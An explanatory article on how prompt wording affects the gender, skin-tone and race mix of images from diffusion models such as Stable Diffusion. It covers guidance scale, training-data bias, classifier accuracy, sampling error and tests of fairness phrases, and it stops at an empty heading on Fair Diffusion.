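# Controlling Demographic Ratios in Diffusion Image Generation with Prompts, Without Retraining

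## How text prompts determine who appears in generated images

Text-to-image models turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Examples include Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download, and the image generators in OpenAI's and Google's chat services. Many prompts name a kind of person without describing their looks, such as "a photo of a doctor" or "a portrait of a nurse". A prompt like this, which doesn't mention gender, race, age or skin tone, is a *neutral prompt*. The model still has to generate a face, and over many images it tends to generate the same kind. *FairT2I* (Sakurai and Sato, 2025) shows nine portraits of a firefighter from Stable Diffusion 3.5-large, all of white men.

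People can change the demographic mix of generated images by editing the text prompt, by hand or with software, without retraining the model or changing its weights (the numbers set during training). An *attribute* is the visible characteristic they want to control, such as apparent gender, age group or skin tone. The *target share* is the proportion of images intended to show a given group, and the *measured share* is the proportion of generated images that a classifier or human annotator assigns to that group.

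### From noise to a picture

Most of these systems are diffusion models, or close relatives. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that later systems built on. For training, take a picture x₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

As the step number t rises from 1 to 1,000, ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the picture is nearly clean at step 1 and almost entirely noise at step 1,000. A neural network receives the noisy picture and t and learns to predict the noise ε. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and true noise.

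Generation runs in the opposite direction, starting from pure random noise. At each step, the network produces a *noise estimate*, its prediction of what to remove. The program subtracts a small part of that estimate, adds back a little fresh noise, and repeats until a clean picture remains. The steps are small because predicting all the noise at once is too hard. The starting noise differs from run to run, so the same prompt produces different pictures, potentially of different people.

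The 2020 model had no text input. Text-to-image systems add a text encoder, a separate network that converts the prompt into lists of numbers called an embedding. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture behind Stable Diffusion. That architecture connects the embedding to the denoising network through cross-attention, layers in which each region of the image uses information from the words of the prompt. Denoising runs on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands at the end.

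Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 use flow matching, a framework that includes diffusion as a special case. This difference seems to have little effect on demographic skew. In their survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) trace bias in both kinds of model to the same three parts: the text encoder, the main network and the image compression.

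### Classifier-free guidance

Nearly all diffusion systems strengthen the prompt's effect with a trick from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they randomly withheld the conditioning information (class labels in their experiments, text in later systems), so a single network learned to denoise both with and without it. At each generation step the network then runs twice, and the program combines the two noise estimates:

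guided estimate = ε(x) + s · [ε(x, prompt) − ε(x)]

Here ε(x) is the estimate without the prompt, ε(x, prompt) is the estimate with it, and s is the guidance scale. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect. At s = 1 the formula reduces to the ordinary prompted estimate. Above 1 it overshoots, pushing the picture further in the direction that separates "with this prompt" from "with no prompt". (Ho and Salimans write the same thing as (1 + w) times the prompted estimate minus w times the unprompted one, with s = 1 + w.)

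Ho and Salimans found that samples became less varied as they raised the guidance scale, and they warned that this could do harm where some parts of the data are already underrepresented. An idealised calculation shows how this could happen. In theory, guidance samples an image x with probability proportional to p(x) · p(prompt | x)^s, where s is the guidance scale. Suppose women are half of the people a model draws with no prompt, and 30% of those it draws for some occupation at s = 1. If all images within a gender fit the prompt equally well, the odds of a woman against a man are (30/70)^s, so women's share drops to about 16% at s = 2 and 7% at s = 3. Real samplers follow the theory only loosely, so these percentages are only illustrative.

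Group shares do drift with the guidance scale in practice. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, found that the skew in FLUX.2, a recent image model, grew with the scale. They also tested a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that earlier researchers had fine-tuned toward balance, and its group shares moved away from the target when the scale changed. They split the deviation from a target into the part present at a reference scale and the part added by changing the scale. A measured share therefore applies only to the guidance scale at which it was measured, and a report that omits the scale is incomplete. For this reason, Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, score a model by its worst gap across a set of scales.

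### Why a neutral prompt gives skewed results

Guidance can only amplify an existing bias, and much of that bias comes from the training images. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) automatically labelled about 200 million depictions of people in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. Roughly 42% showed men and 35% women. About 28% showed White people, around four times the share showing Black people, the next largest group. More than half had no clear cue to race or ethnicity.

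For each term, such as "sailor", they then compared how often women appear in LAION-400M images whose captions contain it with how often women appear in images that Stable Diffusion 1.1 or 1.4 generates from a prompt such as "a picture of a sailor". A linear fit explained about 64% of the variation in the models' output. That is a strong link for such a simple predictor, especially since LAION-400M was only a stand-in for the models' actual training data, which were subsets of the larger LAION-5B. More than a third of the variation remains unexplained.

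*Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison of training data and output. The researchers also developed Fair Diffusion, a steering method that adds a further guidance term to the noise estimate. They audited Stable Diffusion 1.5 on about 150 occupations. They searched LAION-5B for images resembling "A photo of the face of a" followed by an occupation, such as firefighter, teacher or aide, and found 1.83 million. They also generated 250 images per occupation with the same wording. The same face classifier, which makes some errors, sorted both sets into female-appearing and male-appearing people.

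In the training images, 86 occupations leaned male and 64 leaned female, and only about 5% had almost no lean. A skew counted as reflected if the generated share was within four percentage points of the training share. Otherwise, it counted as amplified if the share moved further from an even split and reduced if it moved closer. The generated images amplified the gender skew for 56% of occupations, reflected it for 22% and reduced it for 22%. Coaches were about as skewed as in the training images, designers were less skewed, and the lean for aides reversed. The average over all occupations looked balanced because male-leaning and female-leaning jobs cancelled out, so it is close to useless for detecting skew in individual occupations.

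Friedrich and colleagues also tested CLIP and found that it places images of men nearer to science and engineering, and images of women nearer to the arts and caregiving. They could not determine how much of the shift between data and output came from CLIP rather than the rest of the system. Work on video generators also suggests that the text encoder contributes to gender bias. In the experiments of *FAIRT2V* (2026), text encoders mapped gender-neutral occupation prompts into clusters that correlated with gender, and guidance applied the same embedding at every denoising step.

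Stable Diffusion may amplify the gender bias in its training data much less than it first appears to. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared training and generated images for 62 occupations. Gender shares in the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 initially seemed to be 12.57 percentage points further from an even split than in the training images. But nearly 60% of the training captions mentioned gender, while the prompts never did. Caption writers also mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. For example, 68% of the captions for images of female mechanics included a gender word, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The gap fell to 4.35 points when the researchers kept only captions that had no gender words and closely resembled the prompts, and to 0.68 points when they used the training captions themselves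 as prompts.

Women appeared in 10% of the generated images of engineers, the same share as in training images of engineers whose captions gave no gender. The model had learned fairly accurately what the word "engineer" tends to go with when used alone. It seems to amplify the imbalance when its output is compared with all the training images of engineers, 25% of which included women.

This probably weakens the 56% figure as evidence that the model itself makes the imbalance worse. The Fair Diffusion audit selected images by their resemblance to the prompt and ignored captions, so it too would have counted pictures whose captions said "female". Even if the objection is right, users still get one woman in every ten engineers.

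Seshadri and colleagues found that when a caption stated a gender, the generated image matched it 98.41% of the time. The model had trained on these captions, so other prompts may well do worse, but stating a gender clearly has a strong effect. Words that seem unrelated to gender also have a strong effect. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

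### Choosing a group and getting it

People can intervene at three stages. Filtering the training data requires a new training run, and in one attempt that Friedrich and colleagues cite, bias persisted and the model generalised less well. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further so that its weights favour a different demographic mix, which takes computing power and access to the weights. Control after deployment acts while each image is being generated, without changing the weights, so a user can choose different mixes at different times.

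Sakurai and Sato describe what such control has to achieve with a mixture formula. Let z be the attribute, for instance apparent gender:

p(image | prompt) = sum over z of p(image | z, prompt) · p(z | prompt)

The factor p(z | prompt) is how often each group appears for a given prompt, and p(image | z, prompt) is the distribution of images the model generates for that group. With a neutral prompt, the model's training determines both. Prompt-based control replaces p(z | prompt) with chosen probabilities, which a program uses to draw a group at random and name it in the prompt. The model still determines how the images look. It may fail to show the requested group, or it may also change the clothing, the setting or another demographic attribute, which is called an *off-target change*.

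So there are two separate tasks: decide how often to request each group, and get the model to comply.

The usual answer to the first is statistical parity. Friedrich and colleagues define it for a label y, such as "firefighter", and a protected attribute a with two values:

P(x, y = 1 | a = 1) = P(x, y = 1 | a = 0)

The equation means that an image x with that label is equally likely for either group. For image generation, they turn this into equal target shares, one half each for two groups and 1/k each for k groups. This follows from the equation only if the groups are also equally common overall. In their evaluation, they accept anything within four percentage points of an even split. Some researchers instead prefer proportional representation, which sets the target from workforce or census figures. Default output tends to miss that target as well. Smith and colleagues cite a study in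 which only 8 of 43 occupations were within five points of US workforce statistics.

The second task is where a sound plan can go wrong. The *steering success rate* of a group is the fraction of requests for that group that produce an image of it. Say a program requests women with probability q and men otherwise, with success rate a for women and b for men. Assume too that every image shows one or the other. Women then appear in two ways, through successful requests for women and through failed requests for men:

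expected share of women = q·a + (1 − q)·(1 − b)

In this example, a fair coin decides whether each prompt requests a woman or a man (q = 0.5). The model produces a woman for 95% of requests for women (a = 0.95) and a man for 80% of requests for men (b = 0.80). Out of 1,000 images, the 500 requests for women yield 475 women on average, and the 500 requests for men yield 400 men and 100 women. The expected share of women is 57.5% rather than 50% because the model follows requests for women more reliably than requests for men.

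If the two success rates are equal, the errors cancel only at an even split. For example, if both rates are 90% and the target is 70% women, requesting women 70% of the time produces 66% women.

Anyone who knows the two rates can correct for them by solving for q. To reach a target share t, request women with probability

q = (t − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

In the first example this gives (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.75 = 0.4, so requesting women 40% of the time would produce an even split. With those rates, no choice of q can bring the share of women below 20% or above 95%, because even a program that always requests men gets women 20% of the time. The values of a and b may differ between occupations, wordings and models, and the only way to find them is to generate images and count the men and women in them.

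## How the share of each group is measured

Measuring each group's share of a batch of images means finding the face in each image, labeling it and counting the labels. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, did this for skin tone. They generated 50 images for each occupation and setting, cropped each one to the face with the RetinaFace detector and computed a label from the pixels. They lost fewer than 2% of images to failed face detection, probably because their prompts asked for "a full-color headshot".

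Other prompts produce many more unusable images. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 images with three open models, using prompts such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer". Two annotators labelled every image by hand. They couldn't tell the person's gender in 12.48% of the images, which showed several people, nobody, or someone whose face wasn't visible. Women made up about 24% of all the images but 28% of the usable ones, so a measured share is hard to interpret without knowing whether the total includes unusable images.

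### Tools that assign the labels

FairFace is a neural network trained on photographs of faces. It classifies each face by apparent gender, race and age group. Many audits use it, including the one by Friedrich and colleagues.

A program can classify faces with CLIP, which wasn't built for that, by scoring an image against several captions and picking the closest. *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (Bansal, Yin and colleagues, 2022) uses this method in ENTIGEN, a test of whether fairness phrases in a prompt diversify the output. It first discards any image that CLIP matches better to "a photo of an object" than to "a photo of a person". It then scores the remaining images against captions describing a person who looks like a man, a person who looks like a woman, and a person of uncertain gender.

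The researchers also paid people to label a subset of the images. Three annotators labelled each image, with "Can't judge" as an option, and the majority label was used. CLIP's labels matched the annotators' 78–85% of the time for gender but only 67–78% for skin colour, so the researchers used CLIP only for gender.

For skin tone, a program can skip the classifier and calculate a number from the colour of the face. The Individual Typology Angle is

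ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) · 180/π

where L* is lightness on a scale from 0 to 100 and b* is how yellow (rather than blue) the colour is. A larger angle means lighter skin. Cut-offs then map the angle to the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to sort skin into six types, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Nizam and Davis mostly merge these into light (I–II), medium (III–IV) and dark (V–VI). They repeated their analysis on the ten-step Monk Skin Tone scale and got consistent results.

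The weakness of this method is that its result depends on lighting. A face with L* = 70 and b* = 20 has an angle of 45°, which is type II under the usual cut-offs. If the model draws the same person in dimmer light, so that L* falls to 60, the angle drops to about 27°, or type IV, and the person moves from "light" to "medium". *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports this sensitivity to lighting and shading in generated images. It instead compares generated faces with photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender.

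### Error rates on generated faces

Lyu and colleagues checked seven existing tools against their hand labels, then built an eighth, CLIP-Enhance, which uses CLIP only after other software has removed images with no clear face or several prominent people. Five of the eight show the range:

| Tool | Usable images kept | Unusable images removed | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
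| FairFace | 98.4% | 71.6% | 98.7% | 88.3% |
| CLIP, no filter | 100% | 0% | 97.5% | 90.2% |
| CLIP, ENTIGEN's method | 66.2% | 45.1% | 96.5% | 37.4% |
| CLIP, confident labels only | 19.1% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 94.3% |
| CLIP-Enhance | 97.5% | 82.9% | 99.0% | 92.4% |

All eight tools mislabelled women more often than men. ENTIGEN's method had an overall accuracy of 78%, consistent with the agreement rate that Bansal and colleagues had reported, but it was much less accurate for women than for men. The version that keeps only confident labels was the most accurate of all, but it discarded four in five usable images and overstated one model's gender imbalance by 27%.

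Two studies from 2026 found FairFace much more accurate. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, prompted two recent models for groups such as "three Black women" and took the prompt as the correct label for every face. On 1,832 faces, FairFace got 99.7% of genders and 95.7% of races right. CLIP did about as well, while DeepFace, another common classifier, got 92.7% and 87.7%. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, ran a similar test on eight models and found FairFace's gender labels nearly perfect. They found it less accurate on age, with 73% of labels correct on real photographs and most errors falling in a neighbouring age group.

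The large gap between 88% and nearly 100% for women is probably due partly to the test images. A model prompted for a woman may draw one who is easier to recognize as a woman than it does for a neutral prompt such as "a person who is loyal", and the newer models may also draw clearer faces. The lower figure shouldn't be dismissed, because most audits use neutral prompts.

Small checks against human labels leave a classifier's accuracy uncertain. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), DeepFace matched a human reviewer on 48 of 50 generated images. With so few images, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. The overall rate also doesn't separate errors on women from errors on men.

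### Correcting for labelling mistakes

Suppose the aim is to measure the share of women. *Sensitivity* is the fraction of women that the tool labels as women, and *specificity* is the fraction of men that it labels as men. Then

observed share = true share · sensitivity + (1 − true share) · (1 − specificity)

Take 500 images of women and 500 of men, and FairFace's rates from the table. The tool finds about 441 of the women and wrongly adds about 7 men, so it reports 44.8% women in a perfectly even set. Solving the equation for the true share gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

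true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.448 + 0.987 − 1) / (0.883 + 0.987 − 1) = 0.50.

The algebra is the same as for steering success rates, with the classifier's mistakes in place of the image model's. A steering success rate measured with a classifier reflects both kinds of mistake.

The size and direction of the error depend on the true share. With these rates, missed women and mislabelled men cancel out when women make up about 10% of the images. The tool undercounts women above that share and overcounts them below it.

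Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested the correction on hand-labelled images. Women made up 64.2% of the faces from StyleGAN2, an image generator that takes no text prompt. A classifier with 94.7% sensitivity and 98.3% specificity measured the share as 61.0%, and the correction raised this to 63.8%. For Stable Diffusion and the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", the true share was 18.6%, CLIP measured 20.3% and the corrected figure was 18.7%. They also noted that some published improvements in fairness were smaller than the measurement errors they found.

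The correction is accurate only if the error rates it uses are accurate. Teo and colleagues took their rates from real photographs, which worked well in their tests. But a reading of 44.8% women corrects to 50% with the FairFace rates from Lyu and colleagues, and hardly changes with the near-perfect rates from Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön. The safest course is to label a few hundred images from the batch itself by hand. An inaccurate tool also makes the corrected share less certain, because the formula then divides by a small number. For ENTIGEN's version of CLIP, that number is 0.34, so random error in the observed share roughly triples.

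### Sampling error

Even a perfect classifier sees only a sample of what the model could generate. If the model's true share for a group is p and the batch contains n independent images, the measured share has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

In about 95% of batches, the measured share falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. For a share near 50%, that margin is 13.9 percentage points with 50 images, 9.8 with 100, 6.2 with 250 and 3.1 with 1,000. The Fair Diffusion audit used 250 images per occupation, so its margin near 50% is wider than the four points its researchers tolerate. A four-point margin requires about 600 images.

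*Newer Is Not Fairer* treats the results for 16 of its 80 combinations of occupation and open-source model as only indicative, because they fell within 9.8 points of an even split. Smith and colleagues object that many claims of fairness ignore both sampling error and imperfect labels, which makes it easy to present any shrinking gap as success.

The formula somewhat overstates the error for programs that fix the number of requests per group in advance, since that removes part of the randomness. Extra images don't reduce the rate of labelling mistakes, though, so a tool that misses 12% of women will still miss about 12% in a batch of a million.

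### Two summary scores

ENTIGEN's *diversity score* takes the difference between the two groups' counts for each occupation, ignores the sign, adds these up and divides by the total number of labelled images:

diversity score = Σ |men − women| / Σ (men + women)

A lower score means more diversity, despite the name. A score of 0 means every occupation is evenly split, and a score of 1 means each occupation shows only one group. Suppose a model draws 8 men and 2 women as doctors, and 2 men and 8 women as nurses. There are 10 men and 10 women overall, but each occupation has a gap of 6, so the score is (6 + 6) / 20 = 0.6. The score doesn't show which group an occupation leans toward, so Bansal and colleagues also report a version that keeps the sign of the gap.

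The *alignment error* that Nizam and Davis use works for any number of groups and any target:

alignment error = Σ (measured share − target share)²

If the target is one third each for light, medium and dark skin, and the measured shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, the alignment error is 0.028 + 0.001 + 0.018 = 0.047. Squaring the gaps makes improvements look larger than they are in percentage points, because halving every gap cuts the error by 75%.

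Even if a model picks each group with exactly the target probability, chance keeps both scores above zero on average. Bansal and colleagues generated images in batches of nine. With nine usable images per occupation, a model that picked men and women with equal probability would still average a diversity score of about 0.27. With 50 independent images and three equally likely skin-tone groups, the average alignment error from chance is about 0.013. Differences of that size between two methods may be noise.

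### What the categories leave out

Generated people have no gender identity or ancestry, so the labels describe only how they look to a classifier or an annotator. FairFace has only the labels "male" and "female", so an androgynous face must count as one or the other, and an audit based on it can't show whether a model ever depicts non-binary people. Friedrich and colleagues noticed that FairFace's predictions were less certain when their edits produced less clearly gendered faces. A method could therefore miss its measured target partly because it made people look more ambiguous.

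Race labels have a similar problem. When Wei and colleagues asked 19 people to label faces by race, the raters recognised White, Black and Asian faces 89–97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. FairFace also did worse on Latino and Indian faces, so the researchers merged Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern into "Others". This makes the numbers more reliable but hides whether each of those groups appears at all.

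Measuring skin tone avoids guessing at race, but it isn't a substitute for measuring race, since people of one race can have very different skin tones. Nizam and Davis named races in prompts based on workforce statistics, which use racial categories, but they measured skin tone in the images. For those prompts, they could show that skin tones shifted, but not that the images met the racial target. They calculated alignment error only where the target was a mix of skin tones. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) measures race and skin tone separately, and controls the image style to make both measurements more reliable.

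Counting one attribute at a time can also miss whole groups. A batch can meet targets of half women and half Black people even if every woman in it is white and every man is Black. In the audit by Wei and colleagues, young Black women averaged 1.3% of faces across eight models, about a quarter of what an unbiased generator would produce. Classifier errors can also be concentrated in these groups. The 2018 *Gender Shades* audit, which *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts, found that commercial gender classifiers were wrong on more than 30% of darker-skinned women but nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men. A single sensitivity figure for all women would hide the higher error rate for darker-skinned women.

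When images show several people, auditors must also decide whether to count faces or pictures. Ten images of all-female teams and ten of all-male teams contain equal numbers of women and men, but no mixed team. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön found that methods applying one correction to a whole scene could improve the overall balance while making the people within each image more alike, so they also measure variety within images. Many audits drop group pictures, which can distort a before-and-after comparison because the intervention may change how many people appear. With ENTIGEN's added phrases, for example, Stable Diffusion sometimes drew several people in one image, and those images were then left out of the diversity score.

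## ENTIGEN: adding fairness phrases to the prompt

A user who wants more varied images can add a phrase about fairness to the prompt. Bansal and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this in 2022 with their ENTIGEN benchmark. They took neutral prompts such as "a photo of a doctor" and added phrases such as "if all individuals can be a doctor irrespective of their gender". The phrases could not hint at how anyone should look, so "a female doctor" would not have qualified.

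The benchmark has 246 prompts covering 25 professions, eight things people wear (such as a suit or makeup) and three wedding subjects. The researchers looked at three axes with two groups each: men and women, lighter and darker skin, and Western and non-Western culture. They generated nine images per prompt with each of three models: Stable Diffusion 1.4, minDALL·E and DALL·E-mini. The last two are small public models patterned on OpenAI's DALL·E.

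Some of the added phrases were controls. "If honesty is the best policy" and "if compassion is the basis of morality" sound ethical but have nothing to do with gender, skin colour or culture. If fairness phrases work because of their meaning, the controls should not change the proportions.

### Results for professions

These are the diversity scores for Stable Diffusion (lower means closer to an even split):

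| Phrase added to "a photo of a [profession]" | Gender, CLIP labels | Gender, human labels | Skin colour, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| "if all individuals can be a … irrespective of their gender" | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| "if all genders can be a …" | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| "if all individuals can be a … irrespective of their skin color" | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| "if all skin color can be a …" | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
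| "if honesty is the best policy" | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| "if compassion is the basis of morality" | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The fairness phrases helped. By the human labels, they lowered the gender score from 0.82 to 0.68 and the skin-colour score from 1 to 0.5. But the honesty phrase lowered the gender score to 0.53, further than any phrase about gender did.

That could easily be chance. The human labels cover only two professions, doctor and police officer, with nine usable images of each. Swapping one man for a woman in a mostly male set lowers the score by 0.11. The drop from 0.82 to 0.68 is only slightly larger, so it is weak evidence too. On the CLIP labels, which cover all 25 professions, the honesty phrase made the score slightly worse, while the gender phrases improved it. This favours the fairness phrases, although ENTIGEN's CLIP labels were unreliable for women.

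Almost any change of wording can shift the proportions somewhat. *Newer Is Not Fairer* measured how much the share of men varied across five wordings of the same request, and found a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.3 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But each share came from only 20 images, which gives a standard error of about 11 points near an even split. A good part of this variation, and perhaps of the increase between the two models, is probably sampling noise.

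The phrases also affected attributes they didn't mention. "Irrespective of their gender" lowered Stable Diffusion's skin-colour score to 0.56, almost as much as the skin-colour phrase did. For people wearing a suit, a scarf or makeup, the skin-colour phrase barely changed the skin-colour score (0.65 before, 0.67 after), while the gender phrase raised it to 1.

Some biases reversed, which the diversity score doesn't show. With the gender phrase, Stable Diffusion drew more female than male police officers, and DALL·E-mini drew men when prompted for a person wearing makeup.

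Image quality also fell. Annotators counted an image as good if it showed a recognisable person and matched the prompt. For profession prompts, Stable Diffusion's average number of good images fell from 8.5 to 3 with the gender phrase and to 3.5 with the skin-colour phrase. DALL·E-mini's average fell from 8.5 to 5.5 and 5, respectively. Scores for the altered prompts are therefore probably based on fewer images than scores for the originals.

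The clearest success was on weddings, where adding "from diverse cultures" cut Stable Diffusion's culture score from 0.92 to 0.33 with no loss of good images. The controls barely changed the score (0.82 and 0.92). The phrase may have worked because the word "culture" is associated with concrete images in training. In the training captions searched, it appeared alongside "Indian" 394 times, "Chinese" 322 times and "Western" 75 times.

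### Meaning or keywords?

Bansal and colleagues looked into whether DALL·E-mini was following the ethical advice in its prompts. When they deleted "irrespective of their gender" and kept "if all individuals can be a police officer", the images went back to showing mostly men, so the deleted words mattered. Yet the full phrase appeared only once in the training captions they examined. "Irrespective of" was more common, but in captions about things like microwave parts that fit "irrespective of brand". They left open how the model could respond to a phrase so rare in those captions.

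Deleting the phrase also deletes the word "gender", so this test can't separate the effect of the whole phrase from the effect of one keyword. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023), in *Diversity is Not a One-Way Street*, tested the two separately for skin colour, using DALL·E 2, Midjourney v5 and Stable Diffusion XL. They paired prompts that tended to produce lighter-skinned people with prompts that tended to produce darker-skinned people, such as "a photo portrait of a lawyer" and "a photo portrait of a felon". For each prompt, they tried adding ENTIGEN's phrase, and then adding only the words "skin color" to the end. Three annotators rated the skin tone in 12 images per prompt.

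The phrase pushed images of both lawyers and felons toward darker skin. Correctly following it would have produced more dark-skinned lawyers and more light-skinned felons. In Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL, every lawyer became dark-skinned. Midjourney already generated slightly more dark-skinned felons than light-skinned ones, and the phrase widened the gap. The words "skin color" alone had much the same effect as the full phrase.

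Fraser and colleagues think the cause is how people write captions. People tend to mention skin colour when it departs from what they take as the default, just as they write "blue banana" but rarely "yellow banana". A search for "skin color" in LAION-5B returned mostly pictures of darker-skinned people. The word "gender" isn't associated with a particular group in the same way. A search for it returned mostly covers of gender studies textbooks, which would explain why the researchers' early attempts with gender phrases gave less clear results.

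This is a small study, but the best explanation I can find for the pattern in the evidence is that the phrase pushes the images in one direction, which improves balance when the model starts out skewed the other way. This explanation also fits later work on skin tone. When Nizam and Davis reran ENTIGEN's method in 2026, its alignment error was nearly three times that of the unmodified prompts.

### Why a phrase can't set a ratio

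A fairness phrase doesn't name a group or a proportion. In the mixture formula, it replaces p(z | prompt) with p(z | prompt, phrase), and the model's training determines both distributions. Nobody can adjust the phrase to get 50% women rather than 70%, or predict which it will give. The same phrase may produce 40% women for one job and 95% for another.

Another problem with asking for variety is that diversity is a property of the whole set of images, but a diffusion model normally generates each image with no information about the others. Ten pictures of female doctors are each compatible with the statement that anyone can be a doctor, and nothing in the process compares the images.

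Bansal and colleagues cautioned that models may not reliably produce diverse images even with the added phrases. They wrote that they were studying how systems respond to such phrases rather than recommending them as a practical way to reduce bias.

Larger tests support that caution. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023) applied ENTIGEN's method to Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50 occupations, with 60 images per occupation for the gender test. The average gap between the men's and women's shares fell from 0.67 to 0.56, which is like going from an 84:16 split to 78:22. The average gap between racial groups fell from 0.42 to 0.37, whether the intervention targeted race or gender.

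*FairImagen* (2025) found that naming each group in the prompts balanced gender far better than asking for fairness, but still fell well short of an even split. The comparison covered 100 occupations in Stable Diffusion 3, with 12 images of each, and scored gender balance from 0 (only one gender) to 1 (an even split). Plain prompts scored 0.167, an average split of roughly 92:8. Instructions such as "Please avoid gender bias" raised the score to 0.292 (about 85:15), while dividing the images evenly between prompts that named each group raised it to 0.732 (about 63:37).

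### Tests on later models

Newer image generators follow complicated prompts better, so they might be expected to handle a request for diversity better too. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, tested five of them on five occupations. They generated ten images with a plain prompt such as "A CEO in an office" and ten with an added instruction, about 500 images in all. The instruction asked for a single person and a realistic style, and included the words "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch; avoid stereotypes". Human annotators labelled the results. The table shows the percentage of women before and after the instruction:

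| Model | CEO | Nurse | Software engineer | Teacher | Athlete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70 → 100 | 30 → 29 | 60 → 100 | 70 → 60 | 90 → 71 |
| Imagen 4 | 50 → 90 | 100 → 40 | 0 → 90 | 100 → 100 | 40 → 100 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56 → 33 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 43 | 90 → 100 | 40 → 22 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0 → 60 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
| Grok-2 Image | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 10 |

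Averaged over all 25 combinations, the instruction raised the share of women from 52% to 75%, but it did not make the results more balanced. The average distance from an even split was 37 percentage points both before and after the instruction was added.

Grok-2 Image's CEOs and software engineers went from all male to all female, while its nurses and teachers stayed all female. If the model had followed "avoid stereotypes", some of those nurses should have become men. Race shifted in a similar way in Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, where nurses went from all White to all Black and teachers from all White to all Asian. DALL·E 3's CEOs were one of the better results. They went from 80% Asian to 40% Asian, 20% Black and 40% White, but they also became 100% female.

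With ten images, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 31 points, so many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. A jump from 0% to 100% is far too large for chance to explain. Raza and colleagues list a fixed random seed for FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, which may have made those models' images more alike, but Grok-2 Image had no seed setting and its images were just as uniform. Their sample code for DALL·E 3 requests one image per call, so the model could not vary demographics across a batch.

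### Gender-neutral wording in nine languages

A milder approach is to avoid gendered words in the prompt without mentioning fairness. Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024) tested this on a much larger scale in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, using a benchmark called MAGBIG. They wrote prompts for 150 occupations and 20 adjectives, and native speakers checked the translations. The version published in 2025 has 3,630 prompts in nine languages. They generated 100 images per prompt with each of five models, more than 1.8 million in total, and labelled them with FairFace.

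Languages such as German, French and Spanish have masculine and feminine job titles, and speakers often use the masculine form when they don't know someone's gender. To avoid gendered titles, the researchers replaced them with descriptions, such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession" for "an accountant".

On average, the descriptions brought the gender shares closer to an even split but still left them far from it. The benefit depended heavily on the model and language. For the MultiFusion model, the improvement was clear in French but not statistically significant in English or Spanish. Grammatical gender can't be the whole cause of the bias, because the models also showed strong gender bias in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, where job titles are mostly neutral.

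The descriptions tended to produce scenes of people at work rather than portraits, and the images matched the original request slightly less well. MultiFusion typically needed 122 attempts to produce 100 images with a visible face, up from 109 with job titles. For Lumina, a newer model, the figure rose only from 100 to 105.

In German, the researchers also tried the gender star, a spelling that joins the masculine and feminine forms of a word, as in "Jurist*in" for a lawyer of any gender. It reduced the bias slightly more than the descriptions did. But it often changed men into women and seldom the reverse, so it could make a mostly female occupation more skewed. The researchers traced this to the text encoder, which splits the word into the masculine stem, the star and the feminine ending. The star seems to have little effect, so the result is very close to "Juristin", the word for a female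 lawyer.

The same models generally followed prompts that stated the gender outright. With feminine job titles, they produced almost only women in every language tested, including for jobs they otherwise showed as male.

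## Fair Diffusion: how the steering works

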